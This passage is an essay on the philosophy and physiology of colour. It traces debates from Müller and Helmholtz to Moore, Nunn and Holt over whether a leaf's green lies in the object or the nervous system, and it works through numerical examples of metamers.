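# Where the Quality of Colour Is: In the Perceived Object or in the Nervous System

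## Seeing a green leaf: what has to be located

Colour vision is the ability to tell lights and surfaces apart by wavelength and not only by brightness. It raises a philosophical problem that is older than the science. A leaf looks green, and the green appears to be on the leaf, in the same place as its outline and veins. But a physicist can describe what the surface does to light without using the word "green", by giving its reflectance, the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. A physiologist can also describe the eye and the optic nerve without the word. If the green that the observer sees is in neither description, it is not obvious where the green is.

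Between about 1890 and 1930, philosophers and psychologists argued in detail over where the green of a leaf is located. Some held that it belongs to the leaf, some that it belongs to the organism reacting to the leaf, and some that it requires both. They were mostly concerned with the quality of a colour, meaning what the colour is like as seen, apart from its relations to other colours. Those relations, such as orange lying between red and yellow, form the structure of colours. A person can know a great deal about light without knowing the quality of any colour. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James gave the example of schools for the blind, where pupils learned about reflection, refraction and the spectrum as thoroughly as pupils elsewhere, but even the best of them lacked something that any seeing baby has.

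### From sunlight to the word "green"

The process starts with the illumination. Kume (2017) reports in *Importance of the green color, absorption gradient, and spectral absorption of chloroplasts* that direct sunlight at noon on a clear day carries the most energy between 530 and 580 nanometres, in the green and yellowish green. If one counts photons instead, red predominates. People speak of green light, so the light is a first candidate for "the green". Newton rejected it, holding that the rays are not coloured, properly speaking, and have only a power to stir up a sensation of colour. In any case, the same sunlight falls on the bark beside the leaf, and the bark looks brown.

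The difference between them arises at the surface. *Signature Optical Cues*, a work on monitoring plant health optically, describes how chlorophyll absorbs strongly in the blue and the red and weakly in between, which leaves a peak in the leaf's reflectance at about 550 nanometres. By Kume's calculation, a rice leaf absorbs 78% of the midday energy between 400 and 700 nanometres and an oak leaf 86%, and the leaf reflects about half of the rest. Only about a tenth of the visible light that falls on the leaf is therefore reflected.

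Chlorophyll does not reflect green light, although popular accounts often say it does. *Effects of high light intensity and spectral variability on maize photosynthesis* (2025) cites work by Virtanen and colleagues, who compared leaves of the same species and found that those with less chlorophyll reflected more green light. They concluded that chlorophyll reflects no light and that the cell walls scatter back whatever light the pigment does not absorb. A pale leaf therefore sends more green light to the eye than a green one, yet looks less green, so the amount of light near 550 nanometres cannot be the leaf's green. A better candidate is the leaf's whole reflectance profile, which is higher in the middle of the spectrum than at either end.

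In the retina the light meets three types of cone, the receptors of daylight vision. They are called L, M and S because their sensitivities peak at long, medium and short wavelengths. Each type responds to a broad part of the spectrum, and a cone's signal varies only with the rate at which it absorbs photons. *Sex and vision II* (2012) explains that once a cone has absorbed a photon, all information about that photon's wavelength is lost. Almost any wavelength, at a suitable intensity, could therefore produce the same level of activity in a cone, and *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* (2019) starts its experiments from this fact. So the M cone is the wrong place to look for green, although popular writing sometimes calls it the "green cone". Only the combined responses of all three types could be a candidate for where green is.

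The comparison between cones begins in the retina. Some of its output cells, called opponent cells, fire more when one type of cone is active and less when another is. Two opponent signals then reach the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* (2022) describes them as L–M, the difference between the L and M responses, and S–(L+M), the S response minus the sum of the other two. A green leaf produces a weak S response because its pigments absorb blue light. It also stimulates the M cones more, relative to the L cones, than white paper would in the same light.

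The green is hard to identify with one end of a red–green opponent signal. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* (2024) describes the opponent directions as red–green and blue–yellow, but these labels fit badly. Most people can pick out a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish, which vision scientists call a unique hue, along with the corresponding red, yellow and blue. The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering supposed that opponent processes encode these four hues, but *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* (2020) reports that the opponent signals measured early in the visual pathway do not correspond to his pairs. *Sex and vision II* likewise reports that the lights at which excitation and inhibition balance in the opponent cells are not the lights that people see as unique hues.

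The remaining candidate is activity in the cortex. The signals next reach the primary visual cortex, where most colour-selective cells in macaque monkeys respond best to directions between the two opponent ones. *Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials Elicited from Early Visual Cortex* describes as unsolved the question of how the brain gets from these responses to the colours people see, and researchers have not agreed on which area represents the unique hues. The relevant pattern of activity may well exist, but nobody has yet identified it, so saying that the green is "in the brain" currently names a place but not a known process.

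The last stage is the judgement that the leaf is green, and the report of it. The report depends on more than the light from one spot. James's chapter describes how a grey surface beside a coloured one takes on a tinge of the complementary colour, and how looking steadily at one colour for a few moments alters the next one seen, although the light from the second surface has not changed. The judgement also adds a different kind of candidate for where the colour is, the thing the judgement is about. Someone who says "the leaf is green" ascribes the green, perhaps wrongly, to the leaf and not to their own cortex.

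### Different surfaces that look the same

Because three types of cone respond to light spread over the whole visible range, physically different lights or surfaces can look the same colour under given conditions. Such lights or surfaces are metamers. A small example shows how they come about. Divide the spectrum into four bands, from short wavelengths to long, and let each type of cone respond to each band with a fixed weight. The weights here are invented, to keep the sums short:

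- S = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- M = (0, 4, 3, 1)
- L = (0, 2, 3, 2)

A cone's response is the light in each band multiplied by the cone's weight for that band, added up across the bands. Under illumination of one unit in each of the four bands, surface A, with reflectances (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1), gives S = 0.1, M = 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.8 and L = 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.3. Surface B, with reflectances (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), gives S = 0.1, M = 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.8 and L = 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.3. The cone responses are identical, and so are the opponent signals, at –0.5 for L–M and –5.0 for S–(L+M). Nothing further along the nerve can restore the difference between the two surfaces, because the cone responses do not contain it.

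Many other surfaces also match A. From A to B, reflectance rises by 0.1 in the second band, falls by 0.2 in the third and rises by 0.2 in the fourth. For the M cone these changes add up to 0.4 – 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, and for the L cone to 0.2 – 0.6 + 0.4 = 0. Any multiple of the same change also cancels out, as long as every reflectance stays between 0 and 1. Surface C, with (0.1, 0.55, 0, 0.6), reflects nothing in the band where A reflects most, yet it matches A exactly. Real spectra have far more than four bands, so there are far more ways to change a surface's reflectance without changing the cones' responses.

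A change of light can undo the match. If the illumination in the fourth band doubles, as it might towards sunset, the three surfaces come apart:

| Surface | Reflectance in bands 1–4 | S, M, L in even light | S, M, L with band 4 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 2.8, 2.3 | 0.1, 2.9, 2.5 |
| B | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 2.8, 2.3 | 0.1, 3.1, 2.9 |
| C | 0.1, 0.55, 0, 0.6 | 0.1, 2.8, 2.3 | 0.1, 3.4, 3.5 |

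For C, the L response is now larger than the M response, while for A it is still smaller. A different set of cone weights would also break the match, and people's cones differ somewhat.

Scientists knew the phenomenon well by 1900. In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), the German physicist and physiologist Hermann Helmholtz listed some of the mixtures of spectral light that all look white: red with green-blue, yellow with ultramarine, green-yellow with violet, or green, red and violet together. He contrasted this with hearing, where no chord sounds exactly like another chord of different tones. He concluded that, apart from the effect on the eye, no single combination of lights corresponds to a given colour sensation. Anyone who says that the green of a leaf is simply its reflectance must therefore either identify the colour with a whole family of reflectances, which the human eye seems to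 have picked out, or accept that A and B have different colours that look alike.

### What the disputants of 1900 inherited

The idea that colour is less securely in the object than shape is much older than this physiology. In the seventeenth century Galileo, Descartes and Locke divided the qualities of things into two groups, which are still known by Locke's names. Primary qualities, such as shape, size and motion, belong to a body whether or not anyone perceives it. Secondary qualities are colour, sound, taste, smell and warmth. Galileo wrote that these reside only in consciousness and would vanish without living creatures. Locke held, more cautiously, that a colour is a power in the object to produce a certain idea in a perceiver. The leaf therefore does have something that deserves the name of green, but nothing in it resembles the green the observer sees. According to Helmholtz, Kant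 went further than either and gave space the same status as colour.

Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist of the early nineteenth century, seemed to give the division an experimental basis. He stated his law of specific sense energies in an 1826 book, as the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science notes, and later set it out as ten laws in his handbook of physiology. *Realism without Tears I* (Isaac, 2019) examines each of the ten. Their empirical core is that the same cause can produce different sensations in different senses, and different causes can produce the same kind of sensation in one sense. Current from an early battery is seen as a flash when applied to the eye and heard as a ringing when applied to the ear, and the vibration of a tuning fork is heard as a sound but felt as a tickle on the skin. Light, pressure and electricity all produce sensations of light when they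 act on the eye. Müller inferred that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve the cause excites, and that what reaches consciousness is a condition of the nerve, not a quality of the outer body.

Few would dispute the evidence that one cause can produce several kinds of sensation. The evidence that several causes can produce the same kind of sensation depends on counting the results as the same kind, and the psychologist J. W. Bridges objected in 1912 that people can always tell the abnormal cases from the normal ones. A current on the tongue, for example, does not taste much like food. Isaac replies that people do sometimes confuse them, as when they take a ringing in the ears for a hum outside, and that a person who presses on an eyeball can call the resulting colour "purple" by the same standard as any other purple. For colour, at least, the reply seems sound. Woodward, in *Hermann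 Lotze's Critique of Johannes Muller's Doctrine of Specific Sense Energies*, argues that the philosopher Hermann Lotze's criteria refuted Müller's doctrine in the nineteenth century and that scientists kept it out of loyalty. Isaac thinks this too strong, because the experiments in dispute were a small part of Müller's case.

Müller left open whether the nerve itself or its connections in the brain determine the quality of a sensation. His own evidence favoured the brain, since it included a patient who continued to have visions after losing an eye. Isaac suggests that he held back because phrenology had just given theories of localised brain function a bad name. Müller also thought that extension and motion, which several senses detect, are real properties of external bodies, although no sense reveals the inner nature of those bodies.

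Müller's law dealt with whole senses, so it did not explain colours. The optic nerve serves red, green and blue alike, so its difference from the auditory nerve cannot account for the difference between red and green. Helmholtz called differences between senses differences of modality, and differences within one sense differences of quality. He extended Müller's principle from modality to quality. The extension was fairly direct in hearing, where each fibre of the auditory nerve responds to a single tone from a narrow part of the scale. Isaac notes that Helmholtz counted more than four thousand types of element. In vision there could not be a separate fibre for every hue at every point of the retina, so Helmholtz assumed only three kinds, for red, green and blue-violet, and explained the other colours as combinations of their activity. Equal activity in the red and green fibres gives yellow,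 and activity in all three gives white.

Critics soon found a weak point in the extension. If a difference in quality requires a difference in fibre, then yellow, which looks neither reddish nor greenish to most people, ought to have its own fibre. The American psychologist Edwin B. Holt was one of the new realists, who held that perceived things and their qualities are parts of the world, not mental copies. In *The Place of Illusory Experience in a Realistic World* (1912), he rejected the whole doctrine, partly because physiologists had found that nerve impulses are all alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* places Helmholtz's laboratory research in conflict with the doctrine, although he praised it without reserve in 1878, so it is too simple to regard him merely as Müller's follower.

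In that lecture Helmholtz concluded that sensations are signs of outer things, not images of them, a view that later disputants either adopted or attacked. An image must resemble its object in some respect, while a sign need only recur when the same object acts in the same conditions. Different signs therefore always point to different causes, though one sign may have many causes, as the metamers show. Signs are still useful. If a certain kind of berry forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, a person can learn to expect sweetness from the red, whether or not anything in the berry resembles red as seen.

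### Where the colour is, and where the quality of the experience is

The question of where a leaf's colour is differs from the question of where the quality of the experience is. The first is about what the leaf's being green consists in, if it is green at all. The second is about what makes seeing green the way it is, and not like seeing red. Müller and Helmholtz had good evidence on the second question, that the kind of experience a person has depends on the nervous system. Many readers took this to show that colours are not in things, which is an answer to the first. But someone may consistently hold that the colour is a reflectance and belongs to the leaf, while the quality of the experience depends wholly on the brain. Locke's view already had something of the same form.

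The word "sensation" has helped to hide the difference between a quality and the act of sensing it. James observed that adults use the word both for simple qualities, such as hot or hard, and for the states of mind that acquaint us with them. "Green is a sensation" may therefore mean that green is something sensed, which leaves open where it is, or that green is an act of sensing. Such an act certainly takes place in an organism, but it does not follow that the act is green, any more than that the thought of an old pain is painful.

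James also attacked a view that often accompanied Müller's doctrine, that sensations arise inside the body and the mind then projects them outwards. Müller thought that a little reflection shows that we feel only our own skin when we lay a hand on a table. James collected cases that are hard to reconcile with this. A person who taps the ground with a cane feels the contact at the tip, and a surgeon feels the end of the knife. One of the physician Weir Mitchell's patients, who had lost an arm at the shoulder and had not felt it for two years, cried out "the hand!" when Mitchell applied a current to the nerves. James concluded that supporters of the projection theory mistakenly assume that a sensation must be located wherever the body produces it. In his view, a sensation has no original place inside the body from which it could move, and it acquires a place only as experience connects it with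 other sensations.

This shows that the green need not be in the nerves just because its cause is. But it gives little support to the view that the green is on the leaf. The patient's hand appeared to be where there was no hand, so where a quality appears is no better a guide to where it belongs than where its cause is. The claim that the quality is "in" the nervous system is also ambiguous. It may mean that the quality depends on nervous processes or that it is a property of them, and Müller's experiments support only the first.

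Metamers bear on the question about colour, because they show that surfaces can look alike without having the same reflectance. The flash from a blow on the eye shows that a person can see a colour with no coloured object in view, which bears on the question about experience. It would show that leaves are not green only if a leaf could be green solely by having on its surface the very quality that the observer sees. Locke would have rejected that premise, since a power need not resemble what it produces. The new realists accepted it. They held that the green we see is the leaf's own, and they regarded the distinction between the colour and the quality of the experience as part of the mistake.

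## The view that the green is in the leaf

Anyone who holds that the green an observer sees belongs to the leaf must first deny that "green" names a state of the observer. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued for this denial in "The Refutation of Idealism" (1903), the first essay in his *Philosophical Studies* (1965). Moore was attacking the idealist principle that to be is to be perceived. He reasoned that a sensation of blue differs from a sensation of green, but both are sensations, so they must have something in common. The common element is consciousness, and the element that differs is the object, blue or green. Blue is therefore only one of two elements in a sensation of blue, and anyone who equates the existence of blue with the existence of the sensation of blue confuses a part with the whole.

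Moore thought the confusion easy to fall into because awareness is hard to notice. A person who tries to inspect a sensation of blue finds the blue but looks through the awareness, as if it were "diaphanous". Moore then considered a view that accepts both the awareness and the blue but makes the blue a quality of the awareness. On that view, awareness would be blue in the way a glass bead is blue. He saw no reason to believe this, though he granted that introspection could not settle the matter. He was sure only that he was aware *of* blue, a relation that no bead has to its colour. He held that this relation is the same whether its object is a patch of blue, a table or one's own experience. He concluded that nobody has to work out how to get beyond their private sensations, because to have a sensation is already to know something outside them.

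This argument separates the green from the seeing of it, but it does not show that the green is on the leaf. A limp is distinct from a leg but cannot occur without one, and green might likewise be distinct from awareness but never occur without it. Moore conceded that he could not refute the view that whatever exists is perceived, and claimed only to have removed the usual reason for believing it. To go further, he needed the premise that an object of awareness would be just the same if nobody were aware of it, which he asserted more than he argued for. In the preface to the collection, he called the essay "very confused" and said he was reprinting it because other philosophers referred to it so often.

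### All the colours of a buttercup

The British educationist and philosopher T. Percy Nunn defended the missing premise at the Aristotelian Society in London, in its 1909–10 session. Nasim (2014) collected his paper in *The Emergence of Analytic Philosophy and a Controversy at the Aristotelian Society*. Nunn held that both primary and secondary qualities are in bodies whether or not anyone perceives them, and that they exist there just as people perceive them.

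Nunn was arguing mainly against the philosopher and psychologist G. F. Stout. A buttercup shows one colour at the centre of the visual field and another at its edge, and its colour shifts as twilight comes on or when another colour lies beside it, though the flower itself does not change. Stout inferred that what changes is a sensation, which exists only while someone has it and which represents the flower's real colour. Nunn replied that this inference assumes that a buttercup cannot have all these colours, which nobody had shown. In his view it has them all, and people call one of them "the colour" of a buttercup as a practical simplification, because the flower shows it under ordinary conditions. Everyone already thinks this way about things that have one colour by day and another by artificial light. Nunn also thought that Stout was not entitled to say that sensations represent the real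 colour, because a person must know two things directly for one to represent the other, and Stout allowed direct knowledge only of the sensations.

On this account a leaf really is green at noon and really is some duller colour at dusk. Metamers are consistent with this view. Two surfaces that match in daylight but differ under a lamp have the same colour in daylight and different colours under the lamp. A person who matches them by day is right about their colours in that light, and would be wrong only to expect the match to hold in another light. Nunn explained the matches that colour-blind people make in the same way.

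Nunn applied the idea to warmth as well. When the same water feels warm to one person and cold to another, Stout thought it contradictory to say that the water is both. Nunn thought this no more contradictory than saying that it is both warm and acid. He held that only experience can show which qualities exclude one another, and that it shows warmth and cold do not. He agreed that no part of the water has two temperatures, but he took temperature to be a symbol for the whole collection of hotnesses and coldnesses that the water can present at a given moment, each under its own conditions.

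The position is consistent, and Nunn was not troubled by how many qualities it gives to even the most ordinary object. He compared people who found this extravagant to people who reject immortality because there would be so many souls. A more serious difficulty comes from his treatment of hot bodies, where he admitted that the state of the hand partly determines which hotness it meets. He responded by extending the hot body into its surroundings. It has no sharp boundary, he said, and the hotnesses around it depend partly on nearby bodies. But the hand is one of those bodies, so it is hard to say how a coldness that is already in the water for a warm hand to meet differs from one that the water and the hand produce together.

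The Oxford pragmatist F. C. S. Schiller, replying to Nunn, began with the word "independent" in the title of the discussion. If an independent thing stands in no relations, he suggested, nobody could think of it. If it may stand in relations, he said, realists should publish a list of those that leave its independence intact. Six philosophers in America gave one answer in a joint programme of July 1910, which Holt, Marvin and colleagues (1912) reprinted in *The New Realism*. One of the six, Walter Pitkin, wrote that an object can exist before anyone knows it and after they cease to, and that it can enter and leave this relation without essential change. This meaning of "independent" is clear enough and fits a leaf that someone glances at, but it fits the hand in the water less well, since a warm hand heats the water it touches.

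Samuel Alexander, whose presidential addresses to the Society Nunn cited as support, also placed colours in things, but he did not give every appearance the same standing. His paper "On Sensations and Images" (1910), which Nasim also reprinted, treats colours and smells in the same way as extension and motion. On his view, a colour is a lasting quality of a thing, and a sensation of the colour is a single act in which the quality expresses itself, much as a habit expresses itself in what someone does on one occasion. The thing as a whole is the connected total of its appearances, each of which is real but partial. A column of soldiers looks different from the front and from the flank, and the difference is in the column, because the front and the flank act differently on the enemy. A table likewise looks different from different places because it is different towards them.

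Alexander could therefore admit illusions, which Nunn had tried to explain away wherever he could. He described an illusory appearance as an actual one that is displaced by something the perceiver contributes, and he thought that we can detect it because it does not cohere with the rest of the thing. This test is easier to apply to shapes than to colours. If a stick looks bent in water, we can run a hand along it and feel that it is straight. No other sense detects the colour of a leaf, so we can check how its colour looks only by looking further.

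### Cameras and thermometers

Holt admired both men's papers, and his 1912 essay discussed illusion in more detail than either of them had. The standard objection to realism was that in an illusion a person sees what is not there, so seeing must produce what the person sees, and whatever seeing produces is mental. Holt responded by finding, for each kind of illusion, a device without a mind that does the same thing.

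Pressing one eyeball out of place with both eyes open makes everything look double. Opponents of realism credited the second image to the creative power of the mind. Holt observed that a person blind in one eye cannot produce the effect, even though their mind is just as creative. The doubling depends on having two eyes. A stereoscopic camera, which photographs through two lenses, also makes two images of one object, and nobody calls one of them an illusion. Sharply crossing the eyes and then closing one makes near things look smaller and nearer. Holt compared this to a machine that carves shoe lasts from a model and can be set to make copies smaller than the original.

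Holt treated delay in the same way. Light takes time to arrive, so an observer may see a star that no longer exists. In 1911 Durant Drake inferred from this that the perceived object cannot be the real one. Drake later joined the critical realists, who held that we know outer things through a datum that is not part of them. Holt answered that a photographic plate records the star just as late, and that nobody takes the plate's image for something mental. He added a case from the psychology laboratory that he thought would be more useful to his opponents. When a person's attention lapses for up to about half a second, stimuli that arrive during the lapse may reach consciousness afterwards in reverse order. Holt remarked that the same thing happens to a bunch of delayed telegrams.

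The parallels that bear most closely on colour concern changes in how things look. A wooded hill changes hue repeatedly between morning and evening, though its chemistry hardly alters. Holt pointed out that the light falling on the hill changes, and so does the light it reflects. An observer who saw no change would be mistaken, and a moving film would record the change too. A dark street looks darker to someone who has just walked past a lighted window, and a photographic plate carried past the window also becomes less sensitive to the faint light beyond it. A bowl of water can feel cold to a heated hand and hot to a chilled one. Holt proposed putting two thermometers in the bowl, one heated beforehand and the other kept on ice. The first would register the water as cold and the second as hot.

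Holt's two thermometers settle at the same reading if left in the water. They differ only at first, while the heated one loses heat and falls and the chilled one gains heat and rises. The two hands plausibly differ for the same reason. If so, they do not contradict each other and no mind is needed to explain the difference, as Holt wanted to show. But each thermometer's early readings reflect an exchange of heat between it and the water, so they are not evidence for Nunn's view that the water has both a hotness and a coldness of its own.

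The camera parallels also have a limit. A camera can reproduce doubling, delay and distortion because these concern where and when something appears, and a camera also forms images at particular places and times. But whether it can reproduce a colour is the point in dispute. An opponent can grant that light from the leaf alters the film and still deny that anything on the film is green until someone looks at it. Holt recognised that secondary qualities needed their own argument, which takes up the longest part of his essay.

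### From taps to colours

Holt started from Müller's doctrine. Since nerve impulses are all alike, he looked elsewhere along the route for whatever makes one kind of sensation differ from another. Nobody had found it in the fibres, in the junctions between nerve cells or in the cells of any one lobe of the cortex. The psychologist Hugo Münsterberg had resorted to position alone, so that activity in one spot goes with red and in another with green. Holt complained that this leaves the match between spots and colours an unexplained coincidence. He also objected to the rule of one fibre to one quality, because thousands of separate "red" fibres would all have to produce the same red. The senses are also less separate than the doctrine requires. All but four of the so-called tastes depend partly on smell, and hardly anyone can tell which part. Holt conceded one undisputed case to his opponents,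 which is that touching the chorda tympani, a taste nerve that crosses the middle ear, produces a sensation of taste.

This argument counts more against the doctrine's explanatory power than against its truth. Position in the nervous system might determine the quality even if nobody can say why, and the failure to see differences between cells with the methods of 1912 was weak evidence that there were none.

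Even if nerve impulses do not differ in kind, they may differ in timing, and Holt had good new evidence that in hearing the rhythm of the stimulus reaches the brain. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had reported that a nerve responds to a series of stimuli with a matching series of impulses, whether the stimuli come once a second or five hundred times a second. Lord Rayleigh showed in 1907 that people locate low tones by comparing the phase of the vibration (the point it has reached in its cycle) at the two ears. They could hardly do this unless the nerve impulses followed the rhythm of the sound. The physicist L. T. More found the effect for pitches up to about 1,024 vibrations a second.

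For vision, Holt relied on A. A. Meisling, who had suggested in 1907 that the cones resonate to light as an aerial does to radio waves. Physiologists had discovered a light-sensitive pigment in the rods in 1876, but after decades of searching they had found none in the cones, so a chemical explanation looked doubtful. Holt's colleague G. W. Pierce had told him that an aerial tuned to one wavelength is automatically tuned to a second. The curve relating the two wavelengths had the same form as Helmholtz's curve for pairs of complementary colours. If cones behave in this way, the blue after-image that follows a yellow candle flame results from how the receptors are tuned, and the mind does not invent it.

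Holt's boldest claim was about the quality itself rather than what travels along the nerve. He argued that a secondary quality *is* a rate of succession too fast for the observer's sense of time to follow. His main evidence was an experiment on touch.

Holt described what a person feels when light taps on the skin come faster and faster. Two slow taps feel like two taps with a gap between them. At about three a second, the series begins to feel like a single thing, and the person tries to keep count with the tongue. As the rate rises, counting fails, and so does the inner rhythm that replaces it, leaving only a bare awareness that something is succeeding something else. This awareness fades out only at about 600 taps a second. Meanwhile a distinct quality has appeared, which everyone calls roughness. At still higher rates the roughness passes gradually into smoothness and then into continuous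 touch. The experimenter supplies nothing but taps throughout. Holt concluded that roughness is the number of taps in a unit of time, or their "density", perceived without the gaps between them. He compared this to the way one arrangement of railway sleepers has two different consequences, since the number of sleepers to the mile fixes part of the cost and the distance between them affects the safety.

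Holt found the same transition in hearing. The separate puffs of a siren run together into a tone as the siren speeds up, and over a certain range a listener can hear both the puffs and the tone. He generalised from such cases to every secondary quality. He drew encouragement from the philosopher Franz Brentano's view that a colour lying between two others must contain something of both, since qualities that seem simple could then be compounds. Holt also supposed that all secondary qualities are built from one kind of element, a minimal shock of sensation, and differ only in how densely it recurs. On this view, a colour seems simple because the shocks recur far too fast for anyone to notice them separately.

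The step from roughness to colour was disputed from the start. William Pepperell Montague, another of the six new realists, objected in the appendix to the volume by Holt and colleagues that bringing pulses closer together can yield only a stronger sensation. He argued that a person feels a succession while there are gaps between the effects on the brain, one continuous quality when the gaps close, and the same quality more intensely when the effects overlap. Holt's siren is a fair answer for hearing, because a faster siren sounds higher and not merely louder. His evidence from vision is much weaker. A coloured light that flickers faster and faster looks rough, then smoother, and at 60 to 70 alternations a second the flicker vanishes. By Holt's own description the series ends there, with the observer seeing a steady light and no new hue that depends on the rate of flicker in the way that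 pitch depends on the speed of the siren.

Even for touch, the experiment shows only that roughness varies with the rate of the taps and that a person can be aware of both at once. Holt concluded that the roughness and the rate are one thing, of which the person perceives part, but the result is equally consistent with the rate causing the roughness.

### The searchlight

If green is a rate of vibration, the same rate occurs at the leaf, in the space between the leaf and the eye and, Holt believed, in the optic nerve. This raises the question of which of these is the green that someone sees. Holt's answer depended on an account of consciousness that had no place for Moore's act of awareness. He compared the nervous system to a searchlight moving over a landscape. Whatever the beam falls on joins the group of things lit up, but stays where it was in the landscape. For Holt, a mind is a group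 of this sort, made up of the parts of the world to which a nervous system makes a "specific response".

A body responds specifically to a thing's position by, for example, touching it or pointing at it. It responds specifically to green by reacting in a way that it reserves for that colour. Someone who points to a leaf and calls it green responds to both the colour and the place, so the green in that person's consciousness is the green in the leaf. According to Holt, people put consciousness inside the skull because it changes whenever the brain changes. This does not follow, because the area lit by the searchlight changes with every movement of the lamp but is not inside the lamp. The vibrations do pass through the nerve, but they also pass through the air, and nobody says that a flower's colour fills the air between the flower and the eye. The things the nervous system selects are neither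 mental nor physical in themselves. They count as mental because they belong to the selected group, and as physical because they also belong to another group. This view is now known as neutral monism.

This view depends heavily on the phrase "specific response". Montague complained that he could find no adequate statement of what it meant, and that consciousness might as well be identified with "X". If the response is a bodily movement, consciousness becomes behaviour, a view Montague had attacked elsewhere in the volume. Holt partly conceded this in a footnote, calling the phrase the best name he had so far found for a relation he hoped to describe later in much greater detail. The vagueness weakens the account of colour somewhat, because a response to the green of a leaf is also a response to the light arriving at the eye and to the state of the retina, which both come earlier in the same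 causal chain. Pointing seems to single out the leaf, but a person who has an after-image may point just as firmly at a white wall.

Holt thought the hardest case was the vivid colours that appear in a dream to someone asleep in, as he put it, a box no bigger than a coffin. He answered that a nervous system can generate currents without outside help, and that these may have the same frequencies as the currents of ordinary seeing, so the density that constitutes the colour really occurs. His second answer concerned where the dreamt colours are. Arthur Lovejoy, a critic of the new realism, had objected that a hallucinated object seems to fill a place that other people can see is empty or contains something else. Holt replied that objects in a mirror also appear in places already occupied by things behind it, and that nobody calls reflections mental on that account. He added that all perceived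 things have being but not all are real, and that error is a conflict between judgements, while a hallucinated object contains no judgement about whether it is real.

The comparison with mirrors fails because a mirror shows only what is in front of it, and nothing in the sleeper's box is green. The only things there that could have the required frequency are the sleeper's nerves. Holt must then place the dreamt green either in the nervous system, which he refused to do, or in a space that nothing supplies with colour. Montague thought that much of the essay's evidence would support the view that the objects of consciousness are in the brain, although the essay ends by rejecting that view. In his reply in the appendix, Holt repeated that a brain state is a specific response to its object, but he did not say what the object is when the sleeper's eyes are shut. The colours people see when a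 surgeon passes current through the cortex raise the same difficulty.

### Light vibrates too fast for nerves

Holt presented his frequency theory as a reading of the physiological facts, so it can be tested against them. Green light with a wavelength of 540 nanometres has a frequency equal to the speed of light divided by that wavelength:

3.0 × 10^8 metres per second ÷ 5.4 × 10^–7 metres ≈ 5.6 × 10^14 vibrations per second.

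A nerve fibre needs about a thousandth of a second after each impulse before it can carry another, so it can carry at most about a thousand impulses a second, the figure Holt himself derived from Sherrington. The light vibrates more than 500 billion times for every impulse. Even if the roughly one million fibres in the human optic nerve all fired at their maximum rate in perfect rotation, they would produce a billion impulses a second, still over half a million times too few. Holt noted that Sherrington's result left open whether nerves could carry higher frequencies. But he also wrote that physiology was already showing that nerves carry frequencies up to the violet end of the spectrum, and none of the results he cited went beyond about a thousand a second.

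Holt once wrote more cautiously that the nerve's frequency is "proportioned" to that of the light, which would avoid the problem that light vibrates too fast for a nerve to match. If every frequency is divided by 10^12, visible light from 700 down to 400 nanometres becomes about 430 to 750 impulses a second, which a nerve can carry. Green at 540 nanometres would be about 556 impulses a second. But Holt had evidence that the auditory nerve keeps time with sound in a range that includes 556 vibrations a second. The optic nerve's series for green would therefore have the same density as the auditory nerve's series for a tone of that frequency. If the quality is only the density of one common element, the green and the tone should be the same quality.

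The way the receptors respond to light also rules out the proportional version. Physiologists later found that cones contain light-absorbing pigments, which researchers in Holt's day had looked for without success. A cone's response does not preserve the wavelength of the light it absorbed, so the optic nerve cannot reproduce the light's frequency on any scale. The resemblance between complementary colours and pairs of radio wavelengths is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism.

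The theory that colours are rates of vibration also fails to fit the light that reaches the eye, and Helmholtz's colour mixtures are enough to refute it without Sherrington's work. A leaf reflects a broad mixture of frequencies, and its metamers, which match it in colour, reflect quite different mixtures. Red and green light together can match a pure yellow exactly, although the mixture contains no light of the yellow's frequency. If each colour were a rate, the mixture ought to resemble a chord, in which a trained listener can pick out the notes, but no amount of training enables anyone to see two colours in that yellow. Purple, which people see when long and short wavelengths arrive together, has no frequency of its own in the spectrum.

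The first half of Holt's answer about dreams fails along with the frequency theory, because no current in a sleeper's nerves has the frequency of light. The machine parallels do not depend on that theory, so its failure does not weaken them. Roughness may still be a rate of taps, since a nerve can signal at the rate of taps on the skin, though not at the frequency of light.

A weaker version of the searchlight view survives. In the footnote about "specific response", Holt wrote that realism does not require the nerve to reproduce any character of the stimulus. An organism with three types of cone can respond to green leaves differently from red berries. It is then responding to whatever the many surfaces that look green have in common, not to a frequency. This common feature might be a property of leaves even when nobody is looking, though a creature with different cones would have no reason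 to group those surfaces together. Colour realists today defend roughly this position.

But without the frequencies, Holt can no longer say why a particular physical property should look green. He had accused Münsterberg of leaving the connection between brain and colour a coincidence, and his own account now does the same for the connection between the leaf's surface and its colour. Nunn's account relied less on physics. He held that vibrations in the air accompany a note that is there to be heard, but are neither the note nor the reality behind it. Discoveries about nerves and pigments therefore neither weaken nor support his claim that the green belongs to the leaf.

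## The view that the green is in the organism

The opponents of Nunn and Holt could argue that a green belonging to the leaf itself would explain nothing, without having to disprove that it exists. The cones respond to light according to its wavelengths and intensity, and the nerves respond to the cones. If the leaf's surface also has the very green that an observer sees, that green does not affect the light, the cones or the nerves, and the observer would presumably see the same colour without it.

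This argument counts against a green that exists in addition to the leaf's reflectance, which is what Nunn defended. It does not count against identifying the green with the reflectance, because the reflectance does affect the light. Passmore's *A Hundred Years of Philosophy* says that Nunn's view required him to treat a material thing as a collection of appearances. If the quality arises in the organism, a buttercup can have a single set of physical properties, and its many colours result from differences in the light and in the eyes and brains that the light affects.

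Anyone who takes this view still has to explain why the green looks as if it were on the leaf.

### Lloyd Morgan's three stages

The British zoologist and psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that new qualities appear in evolution when matter reaches a certain complexity, and that nobody could have predicted them from what came before. His explanation in *Emergent Evolution* (1923) divides seeing a green lampshade into three stages.

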